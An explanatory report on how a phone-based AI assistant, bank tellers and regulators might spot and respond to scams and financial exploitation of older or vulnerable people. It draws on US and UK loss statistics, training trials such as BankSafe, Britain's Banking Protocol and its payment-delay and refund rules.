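# When an AI assistant should pause, question or refuse a vulnerable user's financial instructions

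## Financial exploitation, and what a device agent could see of it

Financial exploitation means taking or misusing a person's money through deception, pressure or abuse of trust, whether by a stranger or by someone the person knows. Until recently, bank staff, police officers and relatives had the best chance of noticing it. A device agent is an AI assistant on a phone or computer that can see some of what happens there and act for its user, including by making payments. It may sometimes have a better chance of noticing exploitation than they do.

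Suppose a scammer phones a retired man of 79 and claims to be from his bank's fraud department. The scammer says that someone is using the man's account, that his savings are at risk, and that the bank has opened a "safe account" to hold them until it sorts the problem out. The scammer also tells him to stay on the line. During the call, the man asks the assistant on his phone to move $40,000 to the account number the scammer has just read out. The money is his, his instruction is clear, and he wants the transfer made quickly.

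The US Federal Trade Commission's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) describes three lies that typically open this common script: someone is using your accounts, someone is committing crimes in your name, or your computer has a security problem. Many of these scams start with a pop-up or an email, but the scammer's aim is to get the victim on the phone, where fear and urgency work best and the victim can't talk to a calmer friend. People who think they are fixing a problem, rather than paying a stranger, often stop only when their money runs out. In Britain, tricking victims into sending the money themselves is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Passwords and fingerprint checks don't stop it, because the account holder is giving the order.

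### Strangers, and people the victim trusts

The safe-account call is deception by a stranger. The other main form of financial exploitation is misuse of the person's money by a relative, carer or friend, who may not tell any false story. For example, a son might keep his mother's bank card, a helper might ask for one "loan" after another, or a nephew might use a power of attorney to pay his own bills.

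People who pose as officials or companies use very different tactics from relatives and carers who exploit an older person. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, gathered 13,082 Reddit posts about the exploitation of older people and used a language model to label the tactics in each. Where someone had posed as an official or a company, 45% of the posts mentioned fear or threats and 29% mentioned urgency. Where the exploiter was a relative or carer, the most common tactic was isolating the victim, at 21%, while urgency appeared in 1% of posts and impersonation in almost none. The labels are rough, and people can only post about what they have noticed, but labelling error is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Software that looks only for panic and fake officials would therefore miss exploitation by relatives and carers.

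The remedies differ for a related reason. Delay helps against a stranger on the phone. If the man in the example hangs up and rings the number on his bank card, or mentions the call to his daughter, he will probably discover the scam. An hour's delay does little to stop a son who will still be in the house tomorrow, and a message to the family may go straight to the exploiter. So may a message to a trusted contact, someone the customer has named in advance whom a firm may tell about concerns but who has no power over the account. In these cases, a bank, a social worker or a court is more likely to be able to help. The victim may also know what is going on and fear losing the carer more than the money.

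A romance scammer begins as a stranger, but the posts about romance scams describe something closer to a bad relationship. Persistent contact appears in 73% of them, romantic flattery in 65%, isolation in 14% and urgency in only 4%. These victims are also harder to warn. Across all the Reddit posts that recorded how an older person reacted to a warning, 68% described resistance or continued involvement, and Wang and colleagues found this more often in romance and investment scams than in phishing or impersonation scams.

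### What older Americans report losing

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 201,266 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center from people aged 60 and over, with losses of $7.7 billion out of nearly $21 billion across all complaints. The average loss in this age group was $38,500, and more than 12,400 people lost over $100,000 each, according to HousingWire. The group's losses rose 59% in a year and its complaints rose 37%, according to the law firm Bressler's *FBI Releases Its 2025 Internet Crime Report and Highlights Significant Cyber Threats* (2026), so most of the increase in losses came from more complaints and the rest from a larger average loss.

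The FTC's total is lower. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures the agency published in October 2026. People aged 60 and over reported losing just over $3 billion in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and about $600 million in 2020. Only 46% of the fraud reports gave an age, so the $3 billion excludes losses reported by older people who didn't give theirs. The FTC and FBI totals also come from different pools of complaints. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) explains that the agency leaves FBI data out of most of its age figures because the two agencies record age differently. Adding the two totals would double-count the losses of anyone who complained to both agencies.

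A small number of people bear most of the loss. In 2025, reports of more than $100,000 made up 6% of older adults' loss reports but 70% of the money lost, according to the same FTC report (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that an assistant that took care over large sums would address much of the harm. But a six-figure loss can leave the account in many smaller payments. Among the Reddit posts that made clear whether a scam happened once or repeatedly, nearly half described one that was repeated or still going on.

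Under-reporting also makes the true total very uncertain. The FTC estimates that older adults lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The method behind the previous year's range, $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, shows why the range is so wide. It draws on an earlier study that compared the lists of victims in nine FTC cases with the complaints on file. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, and where it was higher, 6.7% had. The high estimate scales up all reported losses by those rates. The low estimate does the same for smaller losses but assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it.

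That one assumption accounts for nearly the whole gap. By the agency's shares, older people's reported losses of $10,000 or more came to about $5 billion in 2024 (this includes some FBI complaints and a portion of the reports that gave no age). The actual total would be the same $5 billion if every such loss was reported, but about $76 billion if only 6.7% of the money lost was. None of the nine cases had an average loss as high as $10,000, so nobody has measured the reporting rate for these larger losses, which make up nearly all the money.

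Both agencies' figures also mostly leave out exploitation by relatives and carers. The FBI's list of crime types has no entry for it, and a mother who won't tell her sister that her son is stealing from her is unlikely to report him on a federal website.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone who is less able than most people to protect their own interests, permanently or temporarily, because of impairment, isolation, illness, dependence or distress. Rules often use age instead because it is easy to check. In *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, describes its current test for when a broker may stop a suspicious transaction. The customer must be 65 or older, or an adult who the firm reasonably believes has a mental or physical impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. This test covers a healthy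 accountant of 65, but probably not a man of 50 whose wife died last month and who has barely slept since.

The complaint data only partly support treating age as a sign of risk. The FTC found that in 2024 older adults reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults, adjusted for population, and that 74% of their fraud reports described no loss. The agency says they may spot more scams or be more willing to report the ones they spot. Those who did lose money typically lost more, with a median loss of $900 for people 60 and over and $1,650 for those over 80. Some of that difference is due to wealth, because older people are more likely to have retirement savings to lose. According to Novak, in 2025 people over 60 were more than four times as likely as younger people to report losing money to fake technical support, but less likely to report losing it to online shopping fraud.

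Age is a fair guide to how much is at stake and which script to expect, but a poor one to whether a particular person can see through the script today. Mark Lachs, a geriatrician interviewed in KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors*, describes a financial vulnerability that can affect older people whose thinking is normal, especially if they are ill, isolated or losing their sight or hearing. Medical records would also miss some people who are impaired. The same article cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found missed payments and falling credit ratings more likely in the five years before a dementia diagnosis. Fear can also impair a healthy person's judgment. The man with the safe-account call may have full decision-making capacity, meaning he can understand, weigh and communicate this particular choice, and still be too frightened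 to use it well.

FINRA seems to have reached a similar view. In January 2026 it proposed letting brokers delay a payment for up to five business days when they reasonably believe fraud is involved, regardless of the customer's age or capacity. An assistant would also do better to look first at what is happening to the user and treat age as one minor clue.

### What the bank sees and what the phone sees

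A 76-year-old widow in Rhode Island told KFF Health News that a man had phoned her, claiming to be an officer investigating drug trafficking and money laundering. On her phone, he showed her a badge, a photo ID and an article about the supposed case. He called every morning to ask where she was going and warned her his team would be watching. Then he told her to move about $250,000 from her investment account to her checking account and to tell her adviser that the family was buying property. The plan stalled when the adviser asked for details of the property before approving the transfer. The man then sent her to her local bank for $70,000 in cash. The teller said the branch didn't give out that much and quietly messaged the manager, who had known the woman and her husband for years. The manager took her into the office to talk, and the scam ended there.

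She lost nothing, but the scam was caught late. The adviser saw a large transfer with a plausible reason, and the teller saw an odd request for cash. The morning calls, the badge and the threats that gave the scam away had all come by phone. An agent with access to her calls and messages could have detected it before she asked anyone for money, and she might even have asked the agent whether the investigation was real.

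The bank has the advantage of knowing the balance, the years of past payments and whether the payee is new. Its staff may also know the customer and the red flags, which are observable signs that suggest exploitation without proving it. But account records don't reveal every scam. At the branch that saved the widow's money, an older woman later withdrew $9,000 for a kitchen renovation and handed it to a scammer. Neither the amount nor the reason looked strange.

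A device agent could in principle observe who is calling, what the messages contain, whether someone else is watching the screen, and what the user says in their own words. How much it actually observes depends on the permissions that the phone maker and the user give it. An assistant that gets only a typed request has less information than the teller did. An assistant that monitors every call for scams also hears the user's calls to a doctor or divorce lawyer. Hearing a call is also not enough to identify a scam, because real banks do call customers about fraud.

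Screen sharing is a strong clue that a scam is under way, but it also makes it harder for the agent to intervene. A scammer who can see the victim's screen can read the agent's warning and persuade the victim to ignore it. A scammer with remote control can type the instruction himself, and the agent then mistakes it for the victim's. A similar mistake can happen at home if a relative who is exploiting the victim is the one using the phone.

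The agent may also be the one making the payment. Its position is then closer to that of the investment adviser, whom the widow asked to carry out the transfer, than to an onlooker's. If the agent obeys at once, the man loses the minute or two he would have spent typing in the account number, when he might have read his bank's warning. If it declines, he can still open the banking app and make the transfer himself, with the caller guiding him through each screen.

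### Pause, question, refuse, hold

Besides sending the $40,000, the agent has three basic options. It can *pause* for a short time, after which the man can go ahead without anyone's permission. It can *question* him about the payment, its purpose and who suggested it before acting. Or it can *refuse* to carry out the instruction, though he can still pay by another route. A *hold* is a delay that a bank or broker imposes and the customer cannot end alone. It keeps the money where it is, so it restricts the man more than a refusal by the agent does.

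Asking questions takes little effort, but a scammer can prepare the victim for them, as the widow's caller did with his story about property. Wang and colleagues found such coaching in only about 2% of the Reddit posts they studied, though the families who write these posts may never learn what the victim told the bank.

Each of these responses has a downside when the payment is legitimate, and some 76-year-olds do buy property. A *false positive* is a legitimate instruction that the agent or bank treats as suspected exploitation. How often false positives occur depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all instructions that involve exploitation, before anyone considers red flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged instructions that involve exploitation.

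The Reddit study illustrates the problem of false alarms, though with posts rather than payments. The researchers tested a language model on 5,000 posts, of which 687 (about 14%) concerned scams on older people. The model found 94% of these, but its precision was 59%, so about four in ten of the posts it flagged were false positives. The researchers accepted this because they cared more about catching borderline cases than about excluding irrelevant ones. False positives could do more harm with payments, for example by delaying someone's house deposit. Scams are also a far smaller share of payments than 14%, so with the same error rates, most alarms on ordinary payments would be false.

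## What bank staff notice, and the BankSafe training trial

Bank tellers often know their customers, which gives them an advantage over fraud software. FinCEN (2011), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, told banks that this familiarity often makes staff quick to suspect exploitation of older customers. Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019), in *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, surveyed 898 staff at five Irish banks and found that 66.5% had at some point suspected financial abuse of a customer. It is much harder to find out how often such suspicions are right, and an assistant that copied tellers' methods would also repeat their mistakes.

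### FinCEN's red flags

In June 2022 FinCEN issued an advisory listing 12 behavioural and 12 financial red flags for the exploitation of older people, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Issues Analysis of Increasing Elder Financial Exploitation* (2024). US regulators still referred banks to the advisory in their 2024 joint statement, which is covered in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation*.

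Staff at the counter could see or hear most of the behavioural flags. A customer may seem frightened or submissive, or be unable to answer basic questions about the account. They may take instructions from someone on a mobile phone and refuse to hang up, or be frantic to send money for a relative's emergency to a payee with no obvious link to the relative. A carer may stop the customer from speaking, or a new friend may start doing the customer's banking without the proper paperwork. Some flags come out only in conversation, for example when a customer mentions an online partner who wants them to receive money and pass it on.

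The financial flags are mostly changes in how a customer usually handles money. They include withdrawals or transfers unusually large or frequent for that customer, steady withdrawals from a previously dormant account, and savings accounts closed early despite a penalty. Others are bulk purchases of gift cards, a sudden interest in cryptocurrency, bounced payments, unpaid bills, and transfers with a note such as "winnings" or "tech support services".

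A daughter who does her father's banking because of his arthritis could set off several of these flags at once. FinCEN did not say how often each flag also appears in innocent transactions, and without those figures a program's designers can't tell how much weight to give it.

FinCEN later analysed the 155,415 reports that banks and other firms filed between June 2022 and June 2023, which described about $27 billion of suspicious activity. That is roughly $174,000 a report, but it isn't an average loss, since banks also report payments they have stopped and one report can cover many payments. According to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues analysis on elder financial exploitation*, filings then averaged 15,993 a month from mid-June 2023 into January 2024, about 23% above the earlier rate.

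Scams by strangers made up 80% of the reported activity, and banks filed 72% of the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN* (2024). FinCEN calls these cases "elder scams" and uses "elder theft" for cases where the victim knows the perpetrator. The figures cover only what staff and software found suspicious. Theft by people the victim knows is probably under-represented, because a son who uses his mother's card and PIN to take out $200 a week looks much like his mother making the same withdrawals. The totals also don't show how many of the suspicions were correct.

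### Seventy bank staff judge 35 invented cases

Researchers at Brunel University in London tried to find out which signs make professionals suspect elder financial abuse. They began with interviews about real cases, reported in *Framing the detection of elder financial abuse as professional bystander intervention* (Gilhooly, Cairns and colleagues, 2013). Bank staff often mentioned who controlled the customer's money, which nobody in health or social care brought up, but they rarely mentioned the customer's mental or physical state.

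Harries, Davies and colleagues then used these answers to build an experiment, reported in *Detection and prevention of financial abuse against elders*. They showed 70 British bank and building society staff 35 invented cases online. Each case combined up to seven facts: the customer's age, sex, physical health and mental state, who was in charge of the money, who had raised the concern, and what the financial problem was. One case might describe a woman of 86 in good physical health, slightly confused at times and in charge of her own money, who had made an unusual cash withdrawal. Staff rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that abuse was happening and how likely they were to act. Because the facts varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

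The nature of the financial problem accounted for 78% of the variation in the average certainty ratings, against 14% for the customer's mental state and 3% for who was in charge of the money. Age, sex and physical health made almost no difference. With everything else equal, a request to send money overseas to claim a cash prize scored 31 points higher than an unusual cash withdrawal. A companion who seemed to be manipulating the customer scored 25 points higher than the withdrawal, and a relative who, because of the inheritance, objected to selling the customer's house scored 11 points higher. An unexplained overdraft scored about the same as the withdrawal.

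The low ranking of unusual withdrawals is worrying because an unusual withdrawal is often all that a teller sees. The invented cases stated outright that someone had asked the customer to send money abroad for a prize, whereas a real customer may just ask for cash, as the widow in Rhode Island did. Harries and colleagues also warn that staff who are alert to well-known scams may miss small sums taken over a long time.

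Staff gave higher scores for acting (63 on average) than for certainty (56). Harries and colleagues read this as a willingness to act while unsure, and point out that it does little to protect people who are falsely accused. I don't put much weight on the seven-point gap, since "acting" might mean calling the police or just asking one more question.

The experiment has clear limits. Only ten of the 70 participants were cashiers or customer advisers, and most of the rest were managers. Half of the participants finished within 19 minutes, or about half a minute per case. Because nobody was really abusing these customers, the ratings show what makes staff suspicious but not whether their suspicions are accurate.

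Davies, Gilhooly and colleagues (2013), in *Factors influencing decision-making by social care and health sector professionals*, ran a similar experiment with 152 care and health workers and 50 cases. Each step from "fully mentally aware" to "slightly confused" to "extremely confused" added 7.7 points to the workers' certainty, almost the same as for bank staff. When the workers decided whether to act, the person's mental state counted for more than twice as much as the type of problem. Davies and colleagues therefore want training to cover victims whose minds are sound.

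The man who received the safe-account call is one of those. He is alert and runs his own finances, so, based on the bank experiment's estimates, staff would rate his case about 22 points lower than the same case involving a very confused man whose account has a second signatory.

### Teaching students to judge like experts

The Brunel group turned the care workers' judgements into a short online course and tested it in a randomised trial. Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014), in *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, recruited 154 students of medicine, social work, occupational therapy and physiotherapy. All rated 28 cases. Then 78 read an explanation of how experts weigh each fact, while the other 76 received no training, and everyone rated 15 more cases. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' rose from 0.45 to 0.71 in the trained group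 and from 0.45 to 0.55 in the other group.

A second analysis of the same trial suggests a less impressive explanation for this result than better judgement. Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, divided the cases into those the experts rated as clearly high-risk and the rest, and counted how often students flagged each kind.

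| Students | High-risk cases flagged, before | High-risk cases flagged, after | Other cases flagged, before | Other cases flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 67% | 85% | 41% | 44% |
| Untrained | 69% | 69% | 44% | 33% |

After the course, trained students caught more of the high-risk cases than untrained students, but also flagged more of the other cases. The two groups were almost equally good at telling the cases apart, scoring 0.76 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had mainly made students more willing to say that someone was at risk. Harries and colleagues think catching more cases may be worth the extra false alarms, because so much abuse goes undetected.

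But the "other" cases were suspicious too, so the 44% doesn't mean that trained students accused 44% of innocent families. The experts' average certainty across the first 28 cases was about 71 out of 100, so even if they had given all 11 high-risk cases 100, the remaining 17 would have averaged 52. The set contained few if any ordinary customers, who are nearly all of the people a teller serves, so the trial doesn't show how often trained students would have suspected someone who was just buying a car. It also tested them minutes after the lesson.

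### The BankSafe trial

AARP, an American advocacy group for people over 50, tested a training course called BankSafe on bank staff. The free online course takes about an hour. American Banker's *Banks get help from AARP to spot elder abuse* describes a game, loosely based on *Duck Hunt*, in which staff pick out possible abuse from a stream of scenarios. In one role-playing video, a son wants to use his father's house as collateral to start a landscaping business, and the trainee chooses what the employee should do. The red flags include a companion who speaks for the customer, someone seeking power of attorney, large gift card purchases, and a long-standing customer who suddenly moves money to an account with a second name on it.

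AARP piloted the course in 2018 with Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology. The trial ran for six months at 82 banks and credit unions, with about 500 branches in 11 states, according to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*. In the trial, trained staff saved customers 16 times as much money in total as untrained staff and 12 times as much per person, and they reported suspected exploitation at four times the rate.

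AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* reports that trained staff stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, or $865 per employee, while untrained staff stopped $54,384, or $70 per employee. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones. Together they match the 1,816 people in the trial, so the "1,800 employees" in AARP's publicity covers both groups, although some press reports describe all of them as trained. The 16-fold difference in totals is partly a result of the trained group being larger, so the 12-fold difference per employee is the fairer comparison.

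Even that may depend heavily on one customer. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists among the results one customer who avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. If the $900,915 includes that sum, the other savings come to about $385 per trained employee, between five and six times the untrained figure. Preventing that loss is a real achievement, but a case of that size could easily have gone to an untrained teller instead, and then the untrained group would have been ahead.

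### How far to trust the result

The institutions volunteered after AARP invited them to register and offered early access to the course, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most banks. How AARP and Virginia Tech decided which employees would train first matters more. They call the untrained staff a control group but don't mention random assignment in their published summaries. Tossing a coin for each employee would almost never produce groups as uneven as 1,040 and 780. They might have randomised whole institutions, lost many untrained staff along the way, or let managers choose. If managers chose, the trained group may already have had more experienced tellers or busier branches.

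The savings are also hard to verify. To count a saving, someone at the bank has to decide that a payment was exploitation and that the money would otherwise have been lost. Staff who have just taken a course on exploitation are more likely to see a cancelled withdrawal as exploitation and to record it. The published results include no outside check of these decisions and no count of customers whom staff questioned wrongly. If a customer wanted $12,000 to buy a used boat but gave up after ten minutes of questions, the bank could record the $12,000 as saved.

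The same doubt applies to the fourfold rise in reports. Trained staff may have noticed more exploitation, or they may have become quicker to suspect it, as the British students did. Probably both happened. CU Times (2025) reports that Michigan Legacy Credit Union has required all its staff to take annual training developed with Wayne State University, and that its chief executive credits the programme with cutting reported fraud incidents against older and vulnerable members by more than half. AARP treats more reports as a success, whereas the credit union treats fewer as one, and the counts alone can't show whether either is right.

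Still, unlike the British experiments, the BankSafe trial followed working employees for six months. It is fair evidence that a one-hour course gets staff to speak up more often, but much weaker evidence of how much money that saves.

AARP has since used the trial's result to claim much larger savings. An AARP statement put the total saved since 2019 at nearly $300 million, and the organisation more recently raised it to $400 million. According to a footnote on AARP's website, the larger figure combines self-reported account data with the average savings from the 2019 Virginia Tech study. It is therefore an extrapolation rather than a count of stopped payments. At the average of $865 per person, reaching $400 million would take about 460,000 trained employees, each repeating the trial's six-month result once. If that average includes the half-million-dollar case, the extrapolation counts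 that case many times.

The trial also differs from FinCEN's data in who the perpetrators were. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* reports that relatives were the perpetrators in 70% of the cases that staff stopped. This may be because most of the course covers exploitation by people the victim knows.

### How a trained teller asks

One June, a woman in her sixties walked into a Fifth Third branch in Columbus, Ohio, visibly shaken, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She turned down a cashier's check and a wire transfer. The branch manager, India Pitts, had taken the BankSafe course earlier that year. AARP describes what Pitts did next.

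Pitts took the woman into a private office and asked about the boat, which she couldn't describe. Asking for details is useful mainly because scammers often give victims only a sentence or two of cover story, so the victim can't answer a second or third question. The Rhode Island widow's property story failed in the same way. A real boat buyer can usually talk about the boat at length, so the question is little trouble for an honest customer.

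After about 20 minutes the woman explained that someone claiming to be a county sheriff had phoned to say there was a warrant for her arrest because she had missed jury duty. Others posing as a captain and a judge had joined the call. They told her to put $15,000 into a cryptocurrency kiosk in a local shop to stay out of jail. Pitts asked why the police would want cash put into a kiosk, and let her think about the answer rather than simply telling her it was a scam. One of the course videos shows a customer who refuses to believe the banker, and Pitts learned from it that a banker can let customers say what they feel without agreeing with them.

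She also connected the woman with the bank's fraud department and the local police (in Britain, branch staff can call officers to the counter). Then she asked the woman to fetch her phone from the car, where the scammer had been waiting on the line for 40 minutes. Pitts says that was when the woman realized it was a scam, because a real officer would hardly still be there. But she was fully convinced only after she went to the police station and officers confirmed that there was no warrant. When Pitts asked what information she had given the callers, she couldn't remember, so the bank opened new accounts for her and set up alerts.

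AARP picked this story because it ended well, so it can't show how often the method works. The customer's explanation, that she needed $9,000 for a kitchen, was ordinary enough to hold up under a few questions. In the BankSafe pilot, staff often also delayed the transaction or put a hold on the account. Next Avenue reports that they left notes in the customer's file too, so that colleagues would recognise the problem if the customer tried another branch.

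An assistant could have asked about the boat just as well as Pitts did. It would also have known from the start about the 40-minute call, which she discovered late and almost by luck. But an assistant has no private office. The woman had left her phone in the car, so the scammer couldn't hear her conversation with Pitts or coach her through it. An assistant has to ask its questions on the same device the scammer is using to reach her, and if it asks them aloud, he may hear them.

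The table shows who could observe each sign. It assumes that the user has allowed the device agent to see calls, messages and the screen, which many users won't do.

| Red flag | Teller | Bank's software | Device agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer takes instructions by phone while paying | Yes, if the call continues at the counter | Only if the banking app can detect a call | Yes |
| Threat of arrest, prize or online romance behind the payment | Only if the customer mentions it | Rarely, from the payment note | Yes, if it came by call or message |
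| Someone else is viewing or controlling the screen | No | Sometimes, in the banking app | Yes |
| Companion speaks for the customer or won't leave | Yes | No | Rarely, from a second voice |
| Fear, agitation or extreme hurry | Yes | No | Partly, from voice and wording |
| Customer can't explain the payment | Yes, by asking | Only through set questions on screen | Yes, by asking |
| Payment is unusual for this customer | Yes, from memory or account records | Yes | Only with access to past payments |
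| Savings closed early despite a penalty | Yes, if done in the branch | Yes | Only if it handles the request or can read the account |
| Gift cards bought in bulk | Only if the customer buys them there or mentions them | Partly, since it sees the shop and the amount | Yes for online orders, rarely in shops |
| New joint holder or power of attorney | Yes, if the branch handles it | Yes, once the bank records it | Rarely, from messages or documents |
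| New confusion or memory loss | Yes, if they know the customer | Indirectly, from missed or repeated payments | Possibly, from changes in daily use |

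## Britain's police call-outs, payment delays and refunds

Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, bank staff who suspect a scam can ring the emergency number to have police come to the customer, and officers treat the call as a priority. Since October 2024, British banks have also had longer to investigate suspicious payments, and they have had to refund many of the victims whose payments they let through. The refunds give banks a strong financial reason to intervene, so Britain is a good place to look for harm to customers whose payments were legitimate.

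### From a teller's suspicion to a police visit

The Protocol starts when a customer's request seems out of character. Staff might ask what the money is for, or whether someone claiming to be from the police or the bank's fraud department has contacted them, according to the consumer group Which? (2020). If staff suspect a fraud is under way, they try to keep the customer with them and call 999, as the local politician Matthew Barber explained when the scheme reached the Thames Valley in February 2018. Officers come to the branch, investigate, and arrest any suspects still there. Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service, may also attend if the suspect is a rogue trader.

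Action Fraud, the police service that took fraud reports, says help after the visit can include referrals to social services, advice on avoiding fraud, and extra checks on the customer's future payments.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, describes a case from April 2025. A roofing company had cold-called two customers, given them no contract, and taken payments totalling £16,000 on a card machine for work on their gutters. When the roofers asked for another £15,000, the customers went back to their branch. The roofers followed them in a van and waited outside. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both occupants on suspicion of fraud. A phone assistant would probably have noticed very little of this.

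Most people no longer bank at a counter, so the scheme now covers telephone and online banking too. Surrey Police say that call-centre staff can ask for extra checks or alert the police, who sometimes visit the customer at home if the case is urgent and the customer can't get to a branch safely. A visit could also help where a relative controls the victim's phone and would see any message from the bank first.

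Police can also notify a person's bank when they find that the person is vulnerable because of illness, cognitive impairment or pressure from fraudsters. The bank may then monitor the account more closely. Surrey Police say that in many cases the bank hadn't known the customer was vulnerable. UK Finance counted 741 of these notifications in 2025, and 32 of the 45 police forces now send them.

### What "prevented" means

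Action Fraud counted 16,462 emergency calls under the scheme between October 2016 and around the start of 2020. It also recorded 664 arrests and an average of £6,077 of fraud prevented per call. By the end of 2025 the scheme had produced more than 81,000 calls, and UK Finance put the total fraud prevented at £433 million.

The yearly figures show how the scheme has changed. The 2017 figures come from Barber's notice, the 2018 figures from UK Finance, and the 2020 figures from UK Finance's *Finance industry and police team up to stop over £45 million*. The last column and the 2025 average are calculated from the other numbers.

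| Period | Emergency calls | Money "prevented" | Average per call | Arrests | Arrests per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–November 2017 | 1,437 | £11.4m | £7,964 | 116 | 8.1 |
| 2018 | 4,240 | £38m | £8,960 | 231 | 5.4 |
| 2020 | 7,879 | £45.3m | £5,749 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 12,034 | £58.8m | £4,886 | 136 | 1.1 |

Staff now call the police far more often and over smaller sums, and arrests have become rare. Staff may have learned to call earlier, more of the scammers may be phoning from abroad, where local officers can't arrest them, or more of the calls to police may be mistakes. UK Finance doesn't publish enough data to distinguish between these explanations.

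It doesn't explain how anyone calculates the amount of fraud prevented, either. The obvious method is to record the amount the customer asked for. As with AARP's savings figures for BankSafe, the total would include some honest payments and some scams that the customer was about to abandon anyway. It would also include money that the customer later paid the scammer some other way. But the figure could be too low, since a scammer who succeeds once often asks again, as the roofers did. The sums behind the average also vary widely, from £99 to £212,000 in the scheme's first year, according to AOL's *More than £9m worth of fraud stopped in first year* (2017), so the largest case added as much to the total as about 2,000 of the smallest.

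The more serious gap in the data is the number of mistaken call-outs. Roughly 1,200 of the 2025 calls were about honest payments if nine in ten calls were right, and about 6,000 if only half were. It is humiliating to wait in a side room for a police officer because you want cash for a second-hand car, and some customers won't go back.

Without that count, nobody can work out how often tellers' suspicions were right, even after more than 81,000 calls. A company that wanted its assistant to be at least as accurate as a British teller would have no figure to aim for.

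### A bank's duty to pay

By default, a bank must follow its customer's clear instructions, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). A scammer had convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping an official fraud investigation. In 2018 she told Barclays to send £700,000, in two payments, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She later argued that the bank should have suspected fraud and held the money back.

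Her case relied on an older rule, the Quincecare duty. If a company director orders a payment and the bank has reasonable grounds to think the director is stealing from the company, the bank must not simply pay. The Court held that this rule exists because the director may have no authority to give such an order. Mrs Philipp had given a clear order herself, so Barclays had to carry it out without judging whether it was wise. The Court let her pursue a narrower claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to get the money back.

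Like Mrs Philipp, the man who got the safe-account call has been deceived by a scammer, but the instruction is his own. If the scammer had typed it by remote control, it wouldn't be the customer's instruction. An assistant would need to know who gave the instruction before it could appeal to the user's right to spend his own money.

*Philipp* established that banks had no general duty to stop such payments. The ruling didn't forbid them to stop one if their terms allowed it. But they had little time to investigate, because the payment rules normally required them to deliver the money by the end of the next business day.

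### Up to four business days

Parliament extended that limit on 30 October 2024. A bank may now hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order. The power covers sterling payments made within the UK, but not ordinary card purchases, which the shop initiates.

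The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains what counts as reasonable grounds for suspicion. The bank needs an objective, factual basis rather than speculation, though it doesn't have to know that fraud has taken place. An unusual payment isn't enough. The FCA points out that even customers with steady habits sometimes make unusual payments, and that others have erratic accounts for good reasons. An unusual payment is therefore a reason to make further enquiries, which may or may not turn up something suspicious.

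This distinction makes sense for an assistant too. A first transfer of $40,000 to a new account is unusual enough to justify a question. If a caller claims to be from the bank and reads out the number of a "safe account", that is evidence that someone is deceiving the customer.

The FCA's draft included a list of risk factors. Most of the firms that commented on it wanted to change or remove it, partly because they feared it would push them into delaying any payment that matched an item. Others liked it because they thought it would protect legitimate payments. The FCA removed the list and left firms to use their judgement, informed by their own intelligence and fraud software.

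A bank can use the delay only to contact the customer, the police, the receiving bank or another relevant party and decide whether to pay. Once it decides the payment is genuine, it must send it without waiting for the four days to end. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reason by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer is involved in the fraud or the law forbids telling them. The FCA thinks a bank will probably need a real person to answer the customer's questions. During the delay, the money stays in the account and earns interest, but the customer can't spend it.

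A bank that delays a payment must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, including another company's late-payment fee, whether or not it eventually sends the money. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as the FCA's example of a missed investment opportunity, so the customer bears part of the cost of a mistaken delay. By the same reasoning, a customer buying a car would get nothing under this rule for losing it because the seller gave up waiting and sold it to someone else.

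### Why banks now want to stop more payments

Letting a fraudulent payment through became much more expensive for banks on 7 October 2024, when mandatory refunds began. The sending bank must normally refund a victim of APP fraud within five business days, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half. If the man with the safe-account call were British and lost £40,000, his bank and the scammer's bank would each pay £20,000, less a small excess that his bank could charge him.

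Banks can deduct an excess of up to £100 from a refund, and can refuse one if the customer wasn't careful enough, for instance if they ignored a relevant warning. They can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes with traders.

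Many large banks were already giving refunds under a voluntary code they had joined in 2019. In 2023, the code's members returned 68% of the money their customers lost, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). Banks outside the code returned 17%. The bigger change was for receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing even when scammers used their accounts to collect the money.

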